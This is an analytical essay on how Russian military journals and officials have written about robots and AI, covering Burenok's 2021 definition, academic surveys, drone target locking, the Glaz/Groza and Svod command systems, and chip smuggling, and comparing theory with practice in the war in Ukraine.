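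Dul'nev acknowledged that the robots still couldn't detect underground passages or map mixed minefields in detail. They needed communications that an enemy couldn't jam and protection against hostile software. Each type had its own control system, which made cooperation between subgroups difficult. Two years earlier, Unicum's promoters had claimed that it could run on any robot on land, at sea or in the air. Dul'nev's complaint suggests that the army was not benefiting from Unicum.

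Thomas also lists robots that Russia had tested in Syria, including the Uran-6, the Uran-9 and the Skarabey, a 15-centimetre-high device for searching tunnels. He names their tasks but does not say how well they performed.

The AI part opens with the national strategy that Putin decreed in October 2019. The decree defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can simulate human cognitive functions, including learning and finding solutions without a predetermined algorithm, and that at least match human results on specific tasks. This is a stricter test than anything in Thomas's earlier works. An automated control system that follows fixed rules would not meet it, and Unicum might not either, depending on how it assigned its roles. The strategy is mainly civilian, and Thomas picks out two fields from it, economics and self-contained robotic and logistic systems.

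On the military side, Thomas begins with the ERA Technopolis, a research centre that the Defence Ministry opened at Anapa on the Black Sea in September 2018. It had more than 40 laboratories and eight fields of study, including robotics and pattern recognition. AI was among six more fields that the ministry planned to add, and *Army Journal* reported in August 2020 that the centre had added all six that year. Thomas sees this as a "serious commitment" to a military that could compete with any other nation. The laboratories and fields of study are decent evidence of commitment, but they are little help in judging whether Russia could compete.

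The most concrete military project Thomas found was Kashtan ("Chestnut"), an experimental system for developing and training deep neural networks for new weapons and equipment. He dryly notes that the news came out on April Fool's Day in 2020. According to the headline in his footnote, the ministry's spending was 390 million rubles, about $5 million at the time, which would pay for a research team and some computers but hardly for an attempt to lead the world in AI.

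He also summarises a 2019 article by Major General O. V. Maslennikov, who headed the Defence Ministry's information systems department, and three co-authors. They argued that countries which mastered control systems, precision weapons, robotics and cyber security would gain an advantage, and that making decisions was the prerogative of machines or AI systems. Taken at face value, this conflicts with Gerasimov's 2018 speech, in which he called for commanders who could make nonstandard decisions and take justified risks. Thomas summarises both in the same report without remarking on the difference. Maslennikov and his colleagues may have meant only that computers should prepare options for an officer to choose from, but the summary is too short to tell.

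Thomas reports that only one article in contemporary Russian military journals had "artificial intelligence" in its title. It was a 2019 article on forecasting by Ye. O. Bukharov and V. R. Polyakov in *Voennaya Mysl*. They proposed using neural networks, which process data quickly and can handle cases that were not in their training data. Within two years, the journal had gone from publishing a forecasting article that ignored AI to publishing one that recommended it. A weakness of the proposal is that neural networks are less reliable on cases that differ greatly from their training data, which are the cases that most worry forecasters of war.

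Thomas's own footnotes show that the count of one is wrong, however. On the page before the AI part begins, he cites "Air Controller with Artificial Intelligence", a July 2018 *Army Journal* article on a robot for directing ground-attack aircraft. Two titles are still very few, but the mistake is a reason to be careful with his statements about what Russian officers did not write, including the one about Kruglov and Yakupov, because such statements are usually harder to check than this count.

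The longest summary in the AI part is of a civilian article that Darya Bazarkina and Yevgeny Pashentsev published in *Russia in Global Affairs* in 2019. It describes malicious uses of AI, such as fake videos that start a financial panic and driverless vehicles that deliver explosives. It also describes "prognostic weapons", which would use predictions from large amounts of data to steer events such as elections or unrest. Thomas thought the article relevant to the psychological side of information warfare, a subject he had followed for decades. The length of his summary suggests that he had found little on AI by Russian officers.

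### From a list to a subject

By 2021 Thomas was treating AI as a subject of its own, though he gave it only about three pages, in a part of the report that also covered quantum computing. He had been writing about robots since at least 2015, and over that time he mainly shifted from describing the machines to describing tactics.

Some of the new attention to AI reflected events in Russia, since the ERA Technopolis, the national strategy and Kashtan all date from 2018 to 2020. But Thomas was also writing for a different customer. He wrote both 2019 works for US European Command, and signed the longer one as a specialist in information operations. He wrote the two reports of early 2021 for the Army's Futures and Concepts Center, which had an obvious interest in robots and AI. His Russian sources are therefore a better measure of the trend than his tables of contents. He had found two titles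 on AI in the military journals.

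## AI in Russian military writing and practice since 2021

Three months after Thomas's report of January 2021, *Voennaya Mysl* printed the kind of article he had struggled to find, an explanation of what AI is and what an army could do with it. Its author, V. M. Burenok, was a major general in the reserve and president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. He had earlier run a Defence Ministry institute that studies which weapons Russia should develop and buy, so his views had some chance of reaching officials who control budgets. Fink (2021) reviewed the article for the NATO Defense College in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*.

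### Burenok's definition

Burenok begins by criticising a "fashionable tendency" among Russian journalists and military writers to call anything with a few simple algorithms AI. He thought this could lead the country away from building real AI. By his definition, AI makes decisions under serious uncertainty, from incomplete information of many kinds, while the situation keeps changing. It also learns, and improves its own software when it meets a case its designers didn't provide for. An automated control system does none of this. A drone that recognises tanks with a neural network trained in a laboratory arguably wouldn't qualify either, since it learns nothing in flight.

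He saw no point in a military AI as versatile as a person, because it would cost too much and work less efficiently than a narrow one. He also thought algorithms for weapons would be easier to develop than automated command of troops. A weapon has a limited task, but in war "similar situations do not repeat themselves", so nobody can write an algorithm for every case a commander will face. So far, automation had only prepared the information commanders use to make decisions.

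His table lists nine uses, including predicting accidents at military sites, running propaganda bots and planning deliveries of spare parts. He names three priorities for armies worldwide: systems that combine intelligence and identify targets, systems that control groups of robots, and systems that assign weapons to targets. He also lists five unsolved problems, such as formalising how people reason in combat and getting a computer to understand an informal order from someone whose life is in danger.

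The article ends by warning that designers who let even the most perfect system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms are taking "a very risky path", with consequences nobody fully understands. But Burenok's concept of AI includes the ability to improve its own software. On his account, then, the danger is part of the technology he wants Russia to build, and he offers no way to separate the two.

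Fink considers the article important because serious Russian analysis of military AI was scarce, despite "breathless media coverage" of individual weapons. She finds the five problems daunting and expects them to take a long time to solve. She notes that Burenok describes American programmes but only mentions China, and compares neither country with Russia, whose civilian AI sector was well behind both. She predicted that journals like *Voennaya Mysl* would soon carry many more serious articles on military AI.

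### Seven assumptions

Others besides Burenok had already published on AI in Russian military journals when Fink wrote her review in November 2021. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, cite three other *Voennaya Mysl* articles from the first half of that year with "artificial intelligence" in the title. They also cite later articles from more specialised defence journals, including one from 2023 on the risks of AI and one from 2024 on how it works and where to use it. Fink's footnotes show that Burenok had co-written an article with AI in its title in 2018, for a journal on armaments and economics, so Thomas's count of one was even further off than his own footnotes suggest.

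Puranen and Kukkola collected Russian military and foreign policy articles from January 2014 to October 2024, along with Chinese writing from the same period. They marked the references to AI, grouped them by theme and reduced the themes to a few "core assumptions". Together these form what they call a paradigm of warfare, the conception of war shared within a state or group of states, including which weapons work and what counts as a threat. The idea comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists work within a shared framework until enough results contradict it. In a paradigm of warfare, wars take the place of experiments, and a war that doesn't fit the framework can overturn it.

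They find seven assumptions in the Russian material. The first two are that AI will "intellectualise" command and that robots will fill the battlefield. The third is that AI is an asymmetric technology, which lets a weaker side offset expensive weapons cheaply. The fourth is that information superiority decides wars and AI is a way to get it. The fifth is that AI will change military power in kind as well as degree. The last two, which concern the state more than the battlefield, are that AI affects nuclear deterrence and that a great power has to control its own AI to remain sovereign.

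The evidence for the asymmetric assumption is weaker than for the others. Puranen and Kukkola concede that Russian authors don't often state it, and they introduce it through Western scholars who attribute it to Russia. They think it is implied in the way Russians describe AI as both a decisive opportunity and a critical threat. That may be right, but this kind of inference can also lead to mirror-imaging. They also support the claim that AI will shorten wars with a book from 2001, thirteen years before the period they study begins.

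Some Russian authors suggest that AI could make weapon systems five to fifteen times as effective. In Lanchester's model, 1,000 soldiers need to be nine times as effective as their opponents to draw with 3,000. If they are only five times as effective, they lose and the larger side has 2,000 soldiers left. If they are fifteen times as effective, they win with about 630 survivors. A planner calculating the correlation of forces could therefore choose a figure from this range to get almost any result he wanted.

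The Russian articles are conservative compared with Chinese ones. Chinese authors expect people and machines to command together in a "hybrid intelligence", and they predict that AI will break up traditional units. Russian authors usually give AI a supporting role in command and hardly discuss military organisation, which is surprising in a tradition that treats "forms" as half of the problem. Puranen and Kukkola conclude that Russians see AI as an important tool, but more as a threat than an opportunity.

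### Hiking maps and smuggled chips

For two decades Russia's Defence Ministry has worked towards a single automated control system that would link every sensor, headquarters and weapon. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how the war in Ukraine pushed the military towards smaller programs that each do one job. Much of this software was originally civilian. Troops marked targets in AlpineQuest, a map application for hikers, until a version with hidden spyware began circulating in early 2025. Drone crews streamed video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. Russia banned Discord in 2024, but many crews kept using it because they had nothing as good.

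The military has since become more systematic. In mid-2025 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov ordered a single database of the losses that drones inflict on the enemy. The system links each operator's video to a personal number, so instructors can follow his progress and he has less chance to exaggerate his results. The footage also goes into datasets for training AI models. Part of this account comes from a ministry video of Belousov visiting a command post. Bondar treats the video as probable propaganda, but the plan makes sense because few armies have so much footage of real strikes.

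Russian developers rely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, such as Meta's LLaMA, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen. The study's summary presents military use of these models as established practice. In the main text, however, the evidence is largely about the civilian job market, and Bondar infers from it only that the military "will likely" draw on the same tools.

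Hardware is a tighter constraint. In *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, a Jamestown Foundation analysis from January 2026, Sokolov cites the Delta Sprut XL, a computer marketed as Russia's most powerful AI platform. According to its datasheet, it runs on Intel processors and holds up to 20 NVIDIA H200 accelerators, all of which are banned from export to Russia. Russian industry hopes to master 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030. The datasheet lists the computer's capacity, but not how many of these computers the armed forces own.

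Sokolov also describes the V2U, a reconnaissance drone that uses a small NVIDIA module to find its way without satellite navigation. Smuggling enough of these modules for a drone production line is presumably much easier than smuggling enough accelerators to train a leading language model. That would help explain why Russia can field useful AI on drones even though a Russian government-backed centre estimates that the country trails the United States and China by three to five years in generative AI.

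### Robots that fight independently

In 2013 Chekinov and Bogdanov told defenders to expect drones, as well as robots able to fight on their own. The first half of this has come true beyond anything the Russian planners promised. A Russian colonel quoted by CSIS says that unmanned aircraft carry out up to 80 percent of fire missions and strike about 300 targets a day. The old target of 30 percent robots by 2025 looks timid by comparison, although it measured equipment or force structure, and a fire mission is neither. (A Chinese author whom Puranen and Kukkola cite gave the same 30 percent in 2023 as an estimate for Russia, which may be how a Moscow press announcement ends up as a foreign forecast.)

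Most of these drones have a human pilot, and Bondar writes of "limited autonomy". The main advance is automatic target locking, in which the drone steers itself through the last part of its flight. In August 2025 an unnamed defence industry source told the state agency TASS that all new models in the combat zone had this feature and could reach the target without the operator. This is weak evidence that all of them do, because the source is anonymous and comes from the industry that sells the drones. According to Sokolov, the purpose of target locking is to overcome jamming. This fits Gerasimov's 2018 outline of future war, which mentioned robots and attacks on communications together.

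Russian officers repeatedly said they wanted a person to make the final decision. Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, reports their argument that a neural network learns from a limited sample of expert knowledge and official manuals, so it won't find the risky, inventive solution that a good commander might. A lifetime of human experience, they wrote, "does not fit into any computer program in principle". Others expected robots to take over the decisions eventually. His later paper for CNAS, *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), describes this split as a matter of timing, with people firmly in the loop for now and machines replacing them in the long run. The ministry adopted an official concept for AI weapons in July 2022, and the document it published the following March keeps many uses of AI under human control.

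A drone with target locking only partly fits this preference, because a person chooses the target but may lose control of the drone after that. In the early 2020s, some Russian scholars expected autonomous combat robots to take another 10 to 15 years, which would mean roughly the 2030s.

Officials have been less patient. In October 2026 Aleksandr Sidyakin, who chairs the digital committee of Russia's lower house of parliament, predicted that the next war would be an AI war in which "human participation will be minimal", according to The Moscow Times' *В Госдуме призвали готовиться к следующей войне с использованием ИИ* (2026). Sidyakin was arguing for Russian-made AI, and his remark is at most a statement of intent. The following month Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin called AI a key factor in military advantage, according to РИА Новости's *В Минобороны назвали ИИ ключевым фактором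 военного преимущества* (2026). Ten days earlier the state agency had published an expert's explanation of why AI still does worse than a drone operator at finding targets.

None of these sources can show how often Russian drones have picked their own targets, or how often they picked the wrong ones. Wreckage can show which chip a drone carried, but only the people who flew it have the record of how its software performed in combat.

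### Faster command

Command has become faster, as hoped, at the lowest levels of the army, but mostly not higher up. The improvement at the lowest levels comes from Glaz/Groza, a pair of programs whose developer remains unknown. The drone operator puts a crosshair on a target and clicks. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a colleague's tablet, where Groza uses stored firing tables to calculate range, deflection and elevation for the guns. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. Bondar writes that this cuts the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes, though she reports no timed trials.

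No step in that sequence requires AI by Burenok's definition, or by most others. Artillery officers have used firing tables for well over a century, and the programs save time by replacing voice reports and manual plotting. The result is a cheap version of the reconnaissance-strike system that Soviet theorists wanted, with software that can run on a commercial drone's remote control.

The more ambitious project, the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, suffered from unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming. The army reportedly tried it out in a 2016 exercise and put it into production by 2018. In early 2025, Russian military scholars admitted that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine, which already had a battle-management system called Delta. Belousov announced a new Russian system, Svod, in August 2025.

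Svod is now in wide use, according to the ministry. In *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»*, an interview with Сотак (2026) for the newspaper *Kommersant*, Shcherbinin said that all six of Russia's force groupings were using it "to one extent or another" by September 2026, Belousov's deadline. That could mean anything from whole armies to a few command posts. He also insisted that Svod shows soldiers of all ranks what is happening around them and is not an automated control system. *Руска војска* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Србија, adds that only commanders make decisions and issue combat orders.

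The Russian military is introducing AI through separate systems. These gather data from technical sensors, open sources and satellites, identify objects, and recommend what to strike and with which weapon, based on speed, range, accuracy and cost. *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ-систем* (Коммерсантъ, 2026) reports Shcherbinin's statement that the ministry was introducing such systems and that some were in combat testing. *Путин рассказал об активном внедрении искусственного интеллекта в ВС РФ* (Карпенко, 2026) reports that Putin said on 5 December that AI was in use both in commanding troops and in the search for new means of warfare. Both men were describing their own programmes and gave no results, so their remarks are best taken as statements of intent.

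AI may bring a larger gain in paperwork. When Russian commanders plan and run an operation, they spend over 55 percent of their time drafting, presenting and approving documents. According to CSIS, the Russian military rates its AI for images and sound at 6 to 9 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, but Russian assessments put AI for text at only 1 to 3. CSIS adds that no certified text system was in operational use, though this has probably changed. Коммерсантъ's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 people in 35 of the ministry's central bodies now have access to a system built on a language model. These are mostly offices in Moscow, and access is little evidence that the system saves anyone time.

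Burenok's forecast that algorithms would suit weapons sooner than command looks correct. Five years later, AI was steering drones, while the AI for commanders was still in testing. Public sources don't show how often commanders accept the AI's recommendations, or whether they have time to do anything other than accept them.

### The opening days

The third expectation was that the side with better technology could win in the initial period of war. It has been the least accurate, since the war Russia began in February 2022 was still going on in November 2026.

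Some Russian theorists still expect information superiority, gained before a war or in its first phase, to lead to superiority in the air, after which ground forces deal with "whatever resistance is left". Puranen and Kukkola cite two articles for this, one of them from 2024, two years into a war in Ukraine that had gone very differently. Other Russians have called Ukraine a "watershed war" that contradicts earlier theory.

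In 2022, Russia did not have the AI that the theory assumes, and it only began collecting drone data systematically three years later. The invasion is good evidence against a quick victory with the weapons and intelligence Russia had then, but it can't show what a better-equipped attacker would achieve.

Russia's experience since then gives little support to the hope that technology would make wars shorter. In January 2026 Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of the General Staff, and the analyst Ruslan Pukhov described the modern battlefield as a "total extermination zone", where constant surveillance has made the tank more of a target than a weapon. If they are right, an attacker who has to cross open ground is in more danger than a defender who can stay under cover, and the technology may be one reason the war in Ukraine has lasted so long.

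### Theory as a guide to capability

Russian military journals are an imperfect guide to what the military does. Puranen and Kukkola say that the military's academic debates don't entirely match how it prepares for war, since the ministry went on planning for limited high-tech conflicts and nuclear deterrence while its theorists wrote about information superiority. CNAS warns of a large gap between what Russia says about its weapons and what they can do, and expects the same of AI. The published debate may also be getting less informative, as Bendett suspected in 2023 that the more detailed arguments had already moved into classified settings.

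The journals also failed to predict how change would come. The army ended up navigating with a hikers' map and getting its best fire-control software from an unknown developer, and nothing in Fink's account of Burenok's article suggests either development.

Burenok's 2021 article did, however, give a fair idea of what the ministry would be working on five years later. He singled out systems that combine intelligence, control groups of robots and assign weapons to targets. In September 2025 the ministry convened a council to develop a single system for managing drones, and in 2026 Shcherbinin said the ministry was introducing systems to combine intelligence and assign weapons to targets. The match is less impressive because Burenok was describing worldwide trends and Shcherbinin gave the American companies Palantir and Anduril as his examples. Both men may simply have been watching the United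 States, as Chekinov and Bogdanov had.

The vocabulary is the stronger reason to read the journals. Shcherbinin's insistence that Svod is not an automated control system sounds like a quibble unless one knows how much has been promised under that term since the early 2000s. Headlines are a poor substitute for the journals. РИА Новости's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ для принятия решений* (2026) presents the systems in testing as AI "for making decisions", whereas *Kommersant* describes recommendations to a commander. Two days later, the agency reported a speech by Putin in *ИИ может стать еще более мощным оружием в руках человека, заявил Путин* (2026). Its headline states that AI could become a more powerful weapon (*oruzhiye*) in human hands, but its summary has a more powerful tool (*orudiye*), which differs by one letter in Russian.

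So the journals are a decent guide to what the Russian military wants, but not to what it has. To learn what it has, Bondar's team followed more than 150 Telegram channels and groups, where the engineers and volunteers who write the software discuss its problems. These are also open sources, but an analyst who read only Thomas's five periodicals would have missed them.
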